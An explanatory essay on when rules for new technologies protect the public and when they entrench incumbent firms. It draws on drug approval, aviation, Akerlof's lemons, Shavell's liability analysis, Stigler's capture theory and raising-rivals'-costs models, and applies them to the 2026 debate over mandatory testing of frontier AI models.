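# Regulatory capture and regulatory necessity: when rules for new technologies protect the public and when they entrench incumbents

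## What regulating a new technology involves

A government regulates a new technology by placing legal requirements on the people who make, sell or operate it. Supporters of a rule usually argue that it is necessary because it prevents harm that markets and lawsuits would not. Opponents often allege regulatory capture, in which the regulated industry consistently steers regulation away from the public interest and towards its own.

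The regulation of artificial intelligence is currently in dispute. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, called for compulsory testing of the most capable AI models, similar to the testing of aircraft, and for government power to block any that fail. After he set out a further plan on 30 November, David Sacks, co-chair of the US president's science and technology council, called it regulatory capture. In *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*, VandeHei and Allen (2026) summarise the charge as rules that large companies can afford but startups can't.

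### The tools, from the earliest to the latest

Governments have six main tools for regulating a new technology. The tools differ in how soon they take effect, who writes the standard, who does the testing, and who can stop a sale.

Approval before sale acts earliest, because a product is illegal to sell until a regulator accepts evidence that it is safe, and sometimes that it works. Medicines are a familiar example. Under the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act of 1938, as amended in 1962, nobody may put a new drug on the US market without clearance from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which looks at efficacy as well as safety, according to the legal reference site FindLaw. Congress and the FDA write the standard, the company runs and pays for the trials, and the FDA reviews the results and can refuse approval. The company bears the burden of proof throughout, so the FDA can reject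 a drug without showing that it doesn't work. In the dispute behind *Edison Pharmaceutical Company Inc v. Food and Drug Administration*, published by OpenJurist, the FDA turned down a drug called Cothyrobal partly because the application lacked "substantial evidence" that it worked.

Licensing is a legal requirement to hold permission before making, selling or operating something. For example, the state sets and administers the driving test, and it can take the licence away from a driver who turns out to be dangerous, which it could not do by approving only the car. Licences also suit activities that stay risky for decades. A company needs one permission from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to build a nuclear reactor and another to run it (Mark and Scher, 2025, *Governing AI R&D*).

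Certification is a formal finding, by a government or an authorised body, that a product or firm meets a stated standard. Before a new airliner carries passengers, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must issue a type certificate for the design. A separate production certificate lets the manufacturer build aircraft to that design. The FAA writes the airworthiness standards. The manufacturer does most of the testing, and some of its own employees check the results on the FAA's behalf, an arrangement called delegated certification.

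A product can be sold without a certificate unless a law requires one. Underwriters Laboratories, a private American body, writes standards for toasters and tests them, but a shop can generally sell a toaster without its mark. AI companies differ on whether evaluation should come with the power to block a release. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) contrasts OpenAI's proposal of June 2026, under which the evaluator could not block a release, with Anthropic's proposal eight days later, under which the government could.

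Mandatory disclosure leaves the decision to the buyer. The government decides what a food label must list, and the manufacturer works out what the food contains. An inspector can act against a false or missing label, but not against a truthful one that lists a lot of sugar. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on AI transparency, similarly requires developers to publish their safety procedures and report serious incidents. Anthropic backed such laws at the time because, Amodei writes, nobody yet knew what form the risks would take, and detailed rules might have imposed pointless paperwork while missing the real dangers.

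Recalls deal with faults in products already sold. American car makers certify for themselves that each new model meets federal safety standards, and they need no approval before selling it. The government's road safety agency then buys and tests some of the cars, collects complaints, and can order a recall if it finds a defect, though makers start most recalls on their own. How well this protects the public depends on how quickly someone notices a fault and how many of the affected cars the maker gets back.

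Liability, the duty to pay for harm after it has happened, applies last. If a ladder rung snaps, the man who fell can sue the manufacturer even if nobody wrote a standard in advance. A court then decides whether the ladder was defective, usually based on testimony from experts paid by each side, and rarely orders the product off the market. Sellers become careful because they expect to pay, which assumes that they will still have the money and that the victim can trace the injury to them.

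Moving from the early tools to the late ones shifts the burden of proof from the maker, who must show that a product is safe to get approval for sale, to the injured person, who must show fault or a defect to win a liability claim. Most familiar products are subject to several tools at once. A medicine the FDA has approved, for example, can still be recalled, and its maker can still be sued. Arguments about whether to regulate a technology are therefore mostly about which tool to rely on most.

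### Safety regulation and economic regulation

A government can use several of these tools for either safety or economic regulation. Safety regulation deals with whether a product or activity is dangerous, and economic regulation deals with who may enter a market and what they may charge. For decades, American aviation had a separate agency for each. The FAA judged whether aircraft were fit to fly, and the Civil Aeronautics Board decided which airlines could serve which routes and at what fares, until Congress phased out the board between 1978 and 1985.

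People who worry about capture often cite the board's record. In The Alpena News' *Against AI regulatory capture* (2026), the columnist Erick Erickson writes that in 40 years the board never approved a new trunk carrier, meaning a major long-distance airline. Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, the introduction to a volume of studies on the subject, also treat the board as the American case closest to proven capture, but add that evidence of what the airlines intended and did remains elusive.

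Much of the classic evidence of capture comes from regulators of this kind, or from rules that limited who could practise a trade. The earliest suspicions fell on the Interstate Commerce Commission, which oversaw railway rates. George Stigler, the economist whose 1971 theory holds that industries acquire regulation for their own benefit, used occupational licensing as one of his leading examples. Since then, health, safety and environmental rules that cut across industries have grown, and agencies devoted to a single industry have become far less common. Moss and Carpenter, in *A Focus on Evidence and Prevention*, judge that firms now press to shrink regulation considerably more often than to expand it. The history of the Civil Aeronautics Board is therefore a rather poor guide to how an agency that tests for danger will behave.

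The distinction between rules that protect safety and rules that limit the number of sellers is still useful, though the two overlap. A state that licenses hairdressers may cite hygiene and also hold down their number, and the FDA's safety decisions also determine who gets to sell. One way to tell the two kinds apart is to ask whether the regulator can reject an applicant who passes the safety test because the market already has plenty of suppliers. The Civil Aeronautics Board could reject a safe airline on the ground that the route did not need another, whereas the FDA, leaving aside patents and similar exclusive rights, cannot refuse a safe and effective drug on the ground that there are enough drugs.

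### Two ways to be wrong

Any regulator that decides whether a product can be sold will sometimes approve a harmful one (a false approval) and sometimes reject or delay a good one (a false rejection). With the same evidence, it can reduce one kind of error only by accepting more of the other. Gathering more evidence can reduce both, but it takes time and so delays good products too.

By convention, a drug trial may carry up to a 2.5% risk of passing a useless treatment. *Is the FDA too conservative or too aggressive?* (Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat, 2019) calculates what that risk should be for 25 of the most lethal diseases, weighing the harm of approving a useless drug against the harm of rejecting an effective one, given the burden of each disease. The best figure was 27.9% for pancreatic cancer, where patients had no existing therapy and little to lose, and 1.2% for prostate cancer. The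 results depend on how the harms are valued, but they strongly suggest that a single threshold is too strict for some patients and too lax for others.

Regulators have stronger reasons to avoid approving a harmful product than to avoid keeping out a good one. The victims of a mistaken approval can be identified, and newspapers write about them. When the FDA keeps out a good drug, *A Deadly Caution* (FEE, 2015) says, people die but "the bodies are buried in an invisible graveyard". Nobody can point to a particular patient and show that the missing drug would have saved her. *Protection without Capture* (Carpenter, 2004) adds that an agency depends on its reputation for protecting the public, which wins it powers, staff and political support, and that an approval is hard to reverse. Waiting also brings in more information. A sensible official will therefore hold out beyond the point where the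 benefits first appear to exceed the risks.

Let *p* be the chance that a product is harmful, *H* the loss if a harmful product goes on sale, and *B* the loss if a good one stays off the market. A regulator who wants to minimize expected loss approves a product when *p* × *H* is less than (1 − *p*) × *B*. If *H* and *B* are equal, the regulator approves anything with less than a 50% chance of being harmful. If the regulator counts only a quarter of *B* because nobody sees the rest, the cut-off falls to 20%, and products between 20% and 50% stay off the market even though the public would on balance gain from them. These numbers are invented, but any discount on unseen losses lowers the cut-off.

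The asymmetry does not always hold. Patients who already know one another can make delay very visible, and Carpenter gives people with AIDS as an example of an organised group that a drug regulator will want to satisfy. Politicians can also punish an agency for seeming too friendly to industry. Citeline's *Former FDA Commissioner Alexander "Mac" Schmidt (1930-1991)* reports that Senator Kennedy investigated alleged industry bias among the FDA's reviewers during the 1970s. Such political pressure makes caution the safer career choice, so a regulator can become too strict, and badly hurt small newcomers, even if established firms do nothing to bring this about.

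### Does the rule reduce harm, and does it favour incumbents?

A rule can protect the public, entrench incumbents (firms already established in a market), do both, or do neither. These are separate questions, although people often treat capture and necessity as alternatives.

| | Favours incumbents | Does not favour incumbents |
|---|---|---|
| **Reduces harm** | Approval of new medicines before sale | Seat belts in every new car |
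| **Does little to reduce harm** | The Civil Aeronautics Board's limits on new airlines | The old ban on using e-readers during take-off |

Seat belts save lives, and their cost is per car, so a small manufacturer pays roughly in proportion to its sales. The ban on using e-readers during takeoff and landing annoyed passengers on every airline alike. In 2013 the FAA let airlines drop it, after an advisory committee concluded that most airliners could tolerate the devices' radio signals. The Civil Aeronautics Board's limits on entry protected existing airlines from new competition and did nothing for safety, which was the FAA's job.

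Medicines are a difficult case because the same regulation can protect the public and favor large firms. In the early 1960s the FDA declined to approve thalidomide, a sedative that caused severe birth defects in thousands of children in other countries. The 1962 amendments that followed required companies to prove that drugs worked, but they also cut the output of new products more sharply among small firms than among large ones, according to research that Carpenter cites. People can therefore describe the law in opposite terms, depending on which effect they consider, and still have their facts right. Proposed AI rules could well have both effects too. *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way* (Noah, 2026) raises roughly this concern. It argues that saying AI needs no regulation is foolish, but opposes letting Anthropic and OpenAI design the rules.

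A rule that plainly favours incumbents may have nothing to do with capture. Under the definition that Carpenter and Moss use, capture requires that the industry deliberately pushed the rule away from the public interest. Seeing who gains from a rule measures the advantage but does not show what caused it. The industry could just as well benefit by coincidence, through official error, or as a by-product of a rule that serves the public.

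Carpenter showed mathematically how such a by-product could arise. He modelled a drug regulator facing firms with identical political influence and quality, which ruled out capture, and large, old firms still came out ahead. The regulator is more familiar with firms that submit many applications, so it is less uncertain about them and decides sooner, even when their safety records are worse than average. Large firms also tend to reach a new disease first, when patients are demanding any treatment at all, and in the model early arrivals win approval faster than later ones with better drugs. Delay also hurts small firms more, since a year's wait that a large company can absorb may put a start-up out of business. The model cannot show that real agencies are free of capture, but it does show that large firms would be expected to come out ahead with or without it.

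The economist W. Kip Viscusi observed in 1992 that large textile firms, having paid to meet the US workplace limit on cotton dust, no longer asked for changes to it. He presumed that they had come to value the expense as a barrier to newcomers. Carpenter and Moss reply that a rule can survive for other reasons, such as inertia, the many points at which American law-making can stall, or public support. Viscusi may have been right about the motive, but a firm can benefit from a rule without having done anything to bring that about, so a claim of capture needs evidence of what the firm did to gain the advantage.

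Capture can also harm the public without entrenching incumbents. Firms sometimes work to weaken a rule or its enforcement, which Carpenter and Moss call corrosive capture. If inspections become laxer for everybody, incumbents may gain no advantage over their rivals, so a critic who looked only for barriers to entry would miss the harm.

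## The case for rules before harm occurs

Governments leave the safety of most products to buyers and the courts. Buyers stop buying things that don't work, and firms that injure people have to compensate them. The argument for testing, licensing or certifying a product before anyone is hurt is that in some markets neither check works well.

### Buyers who cannot judge quality

In *The Market for "Lemons"* (1970), the economist George Akerlof used second-hand cars to show how bad products can drive out good ones. An owner learns over time whether a car is sound, but a buyer can't tell, so sound cars and bad ones ("lemons") sell at the same price. Owners of sound cars would get less than their cars are worth, so many keep them. This lowers the average quality of the cars still for sale, so buyers offer less, and more owners withdraw.

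Suppose that cars are worth anywhere from nothing to $2,000 to their owners, spread evenly, and that each is worth 50% more to a buyer. These are Akerlof's proportions, with dollars added. Every car should be sold, but buyers can't tell the good cars from the bad. At a price of $1,000, only owners who value their cars at less than $1,000 will sell. Those cars are worth an average of $750 to buyers, so nobody will pay $1,000 for one. The same thing happens at any other price, because the cars on offer are worth, on average, at most three-quarters of the price to buyers. No cars sell, and the public loses an average of $500 per car.

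Akerlof chose cars because they were easy to picture, not because the example was realistic, and people do buy used cars. His evidence from real markets was suggestive at best. In a 1956 American survey, 63% of people aged 45 to 54 had hospital insurance, but only 31% of those over 65 did. He thought insurers avoided older customers because most of those who applied would expect to fall ill, though lower incomes after retirement could also explain some of the gap.

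If the problem is bad products, a government can ban the worst of them. Hayne Leland concluded in *Quacks, Lemons and Licensing* (1979) that such minimum standards raise welfare in a number of cases, although they are generally not the ideal remedy. In Akerlof's car market, suppose inspectors bar every car worth less than $667 to its owner. At a price of $2,000, all the remaining owners will sell. Their cars are worth an average of $1,333 to their owners and $2,000 to buyers, so buyers will pay. A third of the cars stay off the market, but the public recovers $444 of the $500 per car that it was losing.

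A higher standard would do less good. If inspectors barred every car worth less than $1,500, only a quarter of the cars would sell and the public would recover $219 per car. Owners of the best cars would still prefer this standard, since buyers would pay up to about $2,600. Leland found that a trade that sets its own standard is likely to set it too high.

According to the blog Healthcare Economist, minimum standards in Leland's theory help most when buyers care a lot about quality and keep buying when prices rise, and when good quality is cheap to supply. In a working paper for the US Federal Trade Commission, Michael Metzger re-examined the theory and agreed that hidden quality generally produces a lemons market. But he found that a minimum standard may or may not improve matters, so a lemons problem alone doesn't justify one.

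The economist Jonathan Berk is even more sceptical. He told Stanford Graduate School of Business (2018) that prices already fall to reflect the risk of hiring a charlatan, and that standards which force charlatans out reduce competition and raise prices. His argument depends largely on whether good sellers leave when prices fall. A skilled adviser with no better-paid alternative will probably stay, but the owner of a sound car can keep it instead of selling. The argument also works only if buyers bear the harm themselves, because a lower price does not help people who live next to a carelessly run factory.

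### When to rely on lawsuits

Courts can deal with many of the harms that buyers fail to avoid. In *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety*, the legal economist Steven Shavell (1983) identified four factors for choosing between lawsuits and rules: who knows more about the risk, whether the firm could pay for the harm, whether it would face a suit, and what each system costs to run.

Firms often know more than regulators about the dangers they create, which is a reason to rely on lawsuits rather than rules. A baker usually understands the hazards of a bakery better than an official does, and the threat of a suit leaves the baker free to find the cheapest way of avoiding them. But some dangers, such as a drug's rare side effects, show up only in records from thousands of people, and a public agency may know more about those than any single firm.

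Lawsuits also tend to cost less to administer than regulation. An agency has to check careful firms as well as careless ones, while a court examines a firm only after somebody has been hurt. Shavell (2012) showed that this makes the negligence rule, under which a firm pays only if it was careless, inherently cheaper to enforce than regulation. Courts can therefore look at each case in more detail.

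One reason to set rules before harm occurs is that firms may escape lawsuits afterwards. If a solvent leaks into groundwater and causes cancer twenty years later, the victims may not know what made them ill or be able to prove which factory was responsible, and the firm may have closed.

After weighing all four factors, Shavell judged it broadly sensible that society leaves typical accidents mainly to the courts and directly regulates serious hazards to health and the environment.

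### The firm that cannot pay

Suppose a firm with $10 million in assets runs a 1% risk of causing $1 billion of harm. The expected harm is $10 million. But the firm can't lose more than it owns, so its expected liability is 1% of $10 million, or $100,000. A $1 million precaution would remove the risk entirely. Society should want the firm to take it, but the firm would be spending $1 million to save $100,000, so it will refuse.

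If a firm has assets *A* and runs a probability *p* of causing a larger harm *H*, it will pay at most *p* × *A* to remove a risk whose expected cost to the public is *p* × *H*. If a $1 million precaution would remove a 1% risk of disaster, for example, it is worth taking only for a firm with more than $100 million in assets. Liability can therefore work reasonably well on a large firm even if the firm could pay for only a tenth of the disaster. A rule requiring the precaution would cost a small firm $1 million but cost a large one nothing extra, because the large firm would have taken the precaution anyway. The rule would favour incumbents even if none of them had lobbied for it.

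Lawyers call a person or firm that can't pay a court award in full "judgment proof". Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, found that the negligence rule makes the problem milder, because a firm that takes proper care owes nothing. Suppose the $1 million precaution only halves the risk, from 1% to 0.5%. A firm that must pay for any harm it causes, careless or not, saves 0.5% of its assets by taking the precaution, so it needs $200 million in assets for the precaution to be worthwhile. Under the negligence rule it saves 1% and needs only $100 million. Neither rule gives the firm with $10 million enough reason to take the precaution.

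Firms that can't pay for the harm they cause also take up activities they should avoid. Shavell's example is an electric utility with $100 million in assets that builds a nuclear plant capable of causing billions in losses. Safety rules only partly correct this. Even if the utility follows them, it doesn't pay for the expected harm that remains, so it may build a nuclear plant when a coal-fired one would have been better.

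### Bystanders, rivals and lasting harm

People who live downstream from a chemical plant can't punish it by shopping elsewhere if they buy nothing from it. In principle, they could pay the plant to be careful, or the plant could pay them to accept the risk. According to *Environmental Risk Management Through Insurance*, an article published by the libertarian Cato Institute, such bargaining rarely works. People may not know that there is a carcinogen in their water, and contracts between many scattered households and one or more polluters may be too expensive to arrange.

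Competition can discourage firms from preventing harms that buyers don't know about. Suppose two firms make similar heaters for $100 each, and a $5 valve would prevent rare fires that buyers know nothing about. A firm that fits the valve must charge more or earn less on each heater, and its rival can undercut it with a product that looks just as good. Akerlof made a similar point about fraud, whose cost includes both the losses of cheated customers and the trade lost when honest sellers can't compete.

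Irreversible harm strengthens the case for acting early. Suppose a new product would bring the public $10 million of benefits a year, but there is a 10% chance that it is dangerous, and a year of testing would show whether it is. If the danger would cause $200 million of permanent harm before anybody noticed, selling at once carries an expected harm of $20 million, while testing first costs at most $10 million in delayed benefits. If a recall could limit the harm to $20 million, the expected harm from selling at once falls to $2 million, and it is better not to wait. The two cases differ only in how much harm would happen before anyone could stop it.

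### Why a careful firm may want a rule

A company that fits a safety valve to its heaters has good reason to want a law requiring one. If its rival has to buy valves too, the company can protect its customers without losing them to a cheaper heater.

It may also worry about the industry's reputation, since buyers who read about a fire may stop trusting every brand of heater. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, raises this concern about the most capable AI systems. An accident like the one at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979 would damage the reputation of every developer, including careful ones.

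A third reason is that lawsuits are unpredictable. Schwartzstein and Shleifer (2013), in *An Activity-Generating Theory of Regulation*, argue that when courts make mistakes, the risk of an undeserved judgment discourages firms from entering a market or trying something new. If a regulator sets a safety standard in advance and compliance reduces or removes liability, more firms may enter. Such a rule could help newcomers as well as the established firms that asked for it.

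Now suppose the heater firm doesn't care about fires but knows its smaller rival can't afford the valve. It would ask for the same law, cite the same fires and gain the same customers. An outsider who knew only what the firm said and how much it profited could not tell which motive it had. Amodei's call to test AI the way aircraft are tested can be read either way, and a chief executive could easily have both motives at once.

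The details of the rules a firm asks for can help reveal its motives. A firm that wants to keep rivals out will prefer a law that requires its own expensive design, because it loses its advantage when compliance becomes cheap. If the firm instead wants to stop careless rivals from undercutting it, it has little reason to object to a new $1 valve that works as well as its own. This evidence is not conclusive, because a careful firm may sincerely believe that only its own design is safe.

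### Insurance and reputation

One objection to such rules is that insurers can prevent much of the harm, since an insurer that would have to pay for a disaster has good reason to inspect its customers and charge careless ones more. But the firms that most need insurance have little reason to buy it. Shavell gives the example of someone with $30,000 who might cause $100,000 of harm. If he bought full cover, seven-tenths of his premium would go toward losses he would not have to bear without insurance.

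A government can make insurance compulsory, as most American states do for drivers. Shavell (2005) also cites asset or insurance requirements in hazardous waste, construction and banking. For the firm with $10 million in assets, a fair premium for full cover would equal everything it owns. If the insurer can verify that the $1 million precaution has removed the risk, the premium falls to zero, so the firm will take the precaution.

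Compulsory insurance can do more harm than good if the insurer can't see how careful the firm is. The firm pays the same premium however it behaves and loses nothing in an accident, so it has no financial reason to take care. An insurer can check that a sprinkler is installed much more easily than it can judge how well a utility trains its operators.

Trout, who works for a company that underwrites AI risks, thinks insurance could be particularly effective for catastrophes that harm people other than the customer. But he describes cases in which insurers underpriced risks to win business, and he expects AI developers to get suitable cover for catastrophes only if the government requires it. Compulsory insurance is also a rule that applies before harm occurs, and it can keep out small firms, as can a requirement to hold a minimum amount of assets. Shavell describes a chemical plant that could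 cause millions of dollars of losses but whose expected harm is only about $100,000. Requiring every operator to have $2 million would exclude some who could have paid for the expected harm.

Firms' concern for their reputations can reduce the need for rules when customers discover quality soon after buying and expect to buy again. Akerlof listed guarantees, brand names and chains among the ways to counteract uncertainty about quality. A traveller who knows nothing about the local restaurants can choose a familiar chain, and stop going there if the food is bad. Reputation gives much less protection against a danger that takes twenty years to appear or that falls on strangers. It also favours incumbents, because a newcomer has no trusted name, and Akerlof warned that such private remedies can lead to concentrations of power.

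### What regulators need to know

Even when buyers and courts both fail, a rule helps only if officials can identify a precaution that works and check whether firms are taking it, at a lower cost than the harm prevented. Shavell notes that the value of safety regulation depends on the authority's ability to devise suitable rules. If regulators made the $10 million firm buy the wrong $1 million device, the firm would spend the money without making the public any safer.

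But regulators can know less than a firm and still choose a better precaution than it would, given its incentives. The $10 million firm may understand its plant perfectly, but it would bear only a hundredth of the harm, so it has little reason to use what it knows to protect others. An official who could improve on that firm's decisions might make things worse at a firm that expected to pay for all the harm it caused.

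Regulators must also set the standard at the right level. In the used-car example, a cut-off of $667 recovered most of the lost value, and a cut-off of $1,500 recovered half as much. Officials need expert advice to choose the right level, and many of the experts on a new technology work for firms that would profit from a standard that is too high.

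## The case that industry shapes the rules to suit itself

In *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), George Stigler argued that an industry, as a rule, acquires its own regulation and has it "designed and operated primarily for its benefit". He accepted that some measures, such as heavy taxes on whiskey and playing cards, plainly hurt the industries they cover, but he regarded these as exceptions.

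### What an industry can get from the state

A government can compel people, which no private firm can do. Stigler listed four ways in which an industry can profit from that power.

The most obvious benefit an industry can seek from government is a cash subsidy. By 1968 American airlines had received $1.5 billion in "air mail" payments, which they could collect even if they carried no mail. But cash attracts newcomers who want a share of it. Stigler's example was the quotas on foreign oil, which cost the American public at least $5 billion a year in higher prices. He reckoned that $2.5 billion in cash would have been worth as much to the refiners, but they would have had to split it with every new refinery. The official justification for the quotas was that the country needed its own oil in case of war. Stigler replied that a tariff would have been cheaper, because the Treasury would have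 kept the profits.

Regulation can protect an industry by keeping out new rivals. New banks needed federal deposit insurance, and the agency that granted it used this power to cut the rate of entry into commercial banking by 60%. Trucking companies needed a federal certificate to carry freight between states. The number of licensed carriers fell from about 26,000 in 1941 to about 16,000 in 1967, even though the freight they hauled grew immensely and thousands of firms a year applied for new certificates.

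An industry can also ask the state to restrict substitutes for its product, as butter producers wanted with margarine. Finally, it can ask for fixed prices, because firms that are safe from newcomers may still undercut one another. The ban on interest on checking accounts, for instance, stopped banks from using such interest to compete for most ordinary depositors.

Politics reduces these benefits. Small firms have more influence over a legislature than over a market, so they tend to get more than their share. Under the oil quotas, the smallest refineries could import 11.4% of the oil they used each day, and the largest only 3.8%. Stigler's theory therefore predicts that firms already in the industry, including small ones, will do well at the expense of customers and newcomers, not that the biggest firms will always win.

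### Why a few producers out-organise millions of consumers

The oil quotas cost roughly 200 million Americans an average of about $25 each a year. Anyone who spent a weekend studying oil policy and writing to a member of Congress would probably have given up time worth more than the money she could hope to save. A refiner with a tenth of the industry's $2.5 billion gain would have had $250 million a year at stake, enough to justify hiring many lobbyists.

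Voters can't make up for this at elections, because they choose one representative to decide hundreds of questions. Stigler argued that if a congressman refuses favours to ten large industries, all ten will work to elect somebody more obliging. Industries can offer parties the votes and money they need. Most of the people the congressman has saved $25 each won't notice.

Firms face a similar problem. A refiner benefits from a quota whether or not it helped pay for the campaign, so each would like the others to pay. Stigler thought industries with a few large firms could overcome this more easily, but he called that a plausible conjecture, since economists had no satisfactory theory of how groups behave.

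Stigler looked for evidence in occupational licensing. He expected small, organised groups of customers to be able to resist licensing laws, and states with a lot of livestock did license veterinarians, who work largely for livestock farmers, later than other states. The licensed professions in his sample were also much more likely to serve the public directly. On average, about 40% of their members worked for somebody else, compared with 88% in the unlicensed ones. Stigler argued that this was because employers have reason to oppose licensing. But an engineering firm can also judge a draughtsman's work better than a patient can judge a dentist's, so the same pattern would appear if states licensed occupations to protect people who can't assess quality. He also tried to explain when each state first licensed 11 occupations, but more than half of his estimates were statistically insignificant,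 and he conceded that the results were not robust.

### The test on truck weights

Stigler's best-known test concerned the weight limits that American states placed on trucks in the early 1930s. Trucks were taking freight from the railways, especially on short journeys. He therefore expected strict limits in states where the railways' average haul was short, and generous ones where many farmers owned trucks. He also expected states with better roads to allow heavier trucks, since the public would worry less about damage. For four-wheeled trucks in 48 states, he estimated the limit in thousands of pounds as

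12.28 + 0.0336 × *F* + 0.0287 × *R* + 0.2641 × *H*

where *F* is the number of trucks on farms per 1,000 farm workers, *R* is the average rail haul in miles, and *H* is the percentage of the state's highways with a high-quality surface. If the average haul was 100 miles longer, the limit was about 2,900 pounds higher. All three factors were statistically significant, and together they explained half of the variation between states. For six-wheeled trucks, 100 extra miles went with about 7,900 extra pounds, but the equation explained only a quarter of the variation, and the effect of road quality was not significant.

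The results fit Stigler's theory, but they also fit the view that states were protecting the public. In *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"*, Carrigan and Coglianese point out that sparsely populated states would tend to have long rail hauls, because goods travel farther. Heavy trucks would also endanger fewer people there, which is a good reason to allow them. Stigler's equation did not include population density, so it can't distinguish between the two explanations.

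Stigler had better evidence from Texas and Louisiana. Both states limited a truck to a load of 7,000 pounds if it served two or more railway stations, where it could compete with the trains, and to 14,000 pounds if it served only one. Protecting the roads does not seem to explain the difference, since the damage a truck does to a road doesn't depend on how many stations it serves.

### The Civil Aeronautics Board

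One of Stigler's examples was the Civil Aeronautics Board, which had admitted no new trunk airline. It has since become the standard case of a captured regulator. When Congress created the board in 1938, 16 airlines kept their existing routes. By the mid-1970s the board had turned down nearly a hundred requests for new service. Its control of fares also protected the established airlines from price competition with one another.

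The board had no authority over flights within a single state, so economists could compare those flights with the ones it regulated. In *George Stigler 50 Years Later*, by Lancieri, Zingales and colleagues, the regulation scholar Susan Dudley writes that travel between states cost much more per passenger mile than travel within one. Intrastate airlines flew mostly on busy routes in California and Texas, which may explain part of the gap. But *Lower Airline Costs Per Passenger Are Possible in the United States* (1977), in which Congress's auditors at the GAO updated an economist's earlier study, also concluded that the industry could operate more cheaply.

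In 1975 Senator Edward Kennedy held hearings on the Civil Aeronautics Board after it proposed guidelines that would have ended cheap charter fares across the Atlantic, according to the Heritage Foundation's *Airline Deregulation*. Donald Baker, a senior antitrust official at the Justice Department, told the senators that regulators with broad discretion had generally used it to favour the companies they oversaw. The board then set up a review committee, which recommended deregulation.

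The board's abolition is hard to explain with Stigler's theory. If the airlines had acquired their regulation and profited from it, they should have been able to keep it. Carrigan and Coglianese make the same point about trucking, telecommunications and natural gas, all of which Congress and the agencies opened to more competition within a few years of Stigler's article.

### Politicians who balance several groups

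Sam Peltzman, a former student of Stigler's, offered a partial answer in 1976. He assumed that a politician wants support from consumers as well as from the industry, and showed that such a politician will not give the industry everything it wants.

Suppose a product costs $10 to make and the industry earns its highest profit, $1,000, by selling 100 units at $20. If a regulator cuts the price to $19 and sales rise to 110, profit falls by only $10, while customers gain $105. A second cut, to $18, takes another $30 from the industry, and a third takes $50, so the industry fights harder each time. The regulator will stop when the next cut would lose more support among producers than it would win among customers. Organised producers count for more with the regulator than scattered customers, so the price ends up below $20 but well above $10. If something then makes high prices more unpopular,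 or shrinks the profits the industry is defending, the rules may be repealed.

Peltzman saw this happen in 1971, when he was on the staff of President Nixon's economic council and helped draft a plan for more competition in trucking and rail freight. The truckers and their union lobbied hard against it, while the railways and their customers, who stood to gain, did little. In an essay for Lancieri and colleagues, Peltzman recalls that Gerald Ford, then the House Republican leader, summoned everyone involved and told them to kill the plan because it was frightening members with truckers in their districts. Four years later, as president, Ford wanted a deregulation bill on his desk within 18 months, and the whole 1971 agenda became law within about five years. By then inflation had made falling prices politically valuable, and the government was paying billions to cover the losses of a bankrupt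 railway.

### Bootleggers and Baptists

An industry that wants protection does better if a respectable group wants the same thing. In *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983), Bruce Yandle, then an economist at the Federal Trade Commission, argued that protective rules succeed most often when they respond to a real public concern and also move money to an organised group. In his example, Baptists campaign for laws that close bars on Sundays because they think drinking is wrong. Bootleggers, who sell liquor illegally, like the laws because Sunday drinkers have to buy from them.

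Yandle had gone to work for the government in 1976 expecting to teach regulators economics. He found that many already knew a good deal, and that some companies were afraid he would succeed in getting rid of costly rules. He concluded that regulators were minimising their own burdens, such as the risk of a mistake, the trouble of enforcement and the anger of legislators. This helped to explain why officials made petrochemical plants cut emissions by the same percentage at every smokestack. A target for the whole plant would have achieved the same reduction for less money, but a uniform rule is easier to check.

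The bootleggers' support for a law doesn't show that the Baptists are wrong about it. Whether closing bars on Sundays reduces drunkenness depends on how people respond, and the bootleggers' profits are only indirect evidence of that. Yandle has since described AI regulation as a "Baptists and bootleggers" problem, according to Reason's *Bruce Yandle*, and the same caution applies there.

### How a costly rule can raise a firm's profits

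A company can gain from a rule that raises its own costs if the rule hurts its rivals more. In *Raising Rivals' Costs*, Salop and Scheffman (1983) work out when this happens and explain the strategy's advantages over selling below cost to drive out a competitor. A large firm that cuts its prices loses money faster than its smaller rival and has to hope to recover the loss later. A costly rule can be profitable at once, even if the rivals stay in business, and may be hard to reverse. One of their examples is a compulsory product standard that shuts out rivals and costs the large firm almost nothing.

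Suppose a large firm sells *x* units at a price *P* and an average cost *A*, so its profit is *x* × (*P* − *A*). A new rule raises its average cost by *a* and the price at which it can sell *x* units by *d*. If it keeps selling *x* units, its profit changes by *x* × (*d* − *a*). The firm therefore gains whenever the rule raises the price by more than it raises the firm's average cost. It may gain even more by changing its output.

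The size of *d* depends on how rivals and customers respond. Say the rule adds *c* to the cost of each unit that rivals make. They recover *d* of this through the higher price, so they are worse off by *c* − *d* a unit and produce less. If the large firm's output stays the same, customers' purchases must fall by exactly as much as the rivals' output does. Let *e* be the percentage by which customers cut their purchases when the price rises by 1%, *r* the percentage by which rivals change their output when their return per unit changes by the equivalent of 1% of the price, and *s* the large firm's share of the market. Then for small changes

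*e* × *d* = (1 − *s*) × *r* × (*c* − *d*)

and so

*d* = *c* × (1 − *s*)*r* / (*e* + (1 − *s*)*r*)

If the large firm has half the market, and if *e* is 1 and *r* is 2, the price rises by half of the rivals' extra cost. A rule that adds $20 to each unit the rivals make would raise the price by $10, and the large firm would gain as long as its own average cost rose by less than $10. If customers would leave at the slightest increase, the price could not rise and the strategy would fail.

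A safety test is often a fixed cost, which a firm pays once however many units it sells. Hviid and Olczak, in *Raising rivals fixed costs*, note that the traditional theory concentrated on costs that vary with output. A fixed cost does not make the next unit more expensive, so a small firm that has paid for the test has no reason to produce less. The price rises only if some small firms close or never start.

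Suppose every firm has to pass a $5 million test. The test costs $5 a unit for a firm that sells a million units and $50 a unit for one that sells 100,000. Small firms that were earning less than $50 a unit can't afford it at the old price. If enough of them close for the price to rise by $20, the large firm makes an extra $15 on each unit, or $15 million in all, with its sales unchanged. It will probably pick up some of its former rivals' customers too. A small firm that stayed open would be $30 a unit worse off. With a $20 price increase, the test benefits every firm that sells more than 250,000 units.

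These sums are the same whether the test catches a deadly defect or nothing. A useful test could leave customers better off despite the higher price if it made them value the product more. The large firm's advantage shrinks if small firms can take a cheaper test, and real rules vary widely in how much of their cost is fixed.

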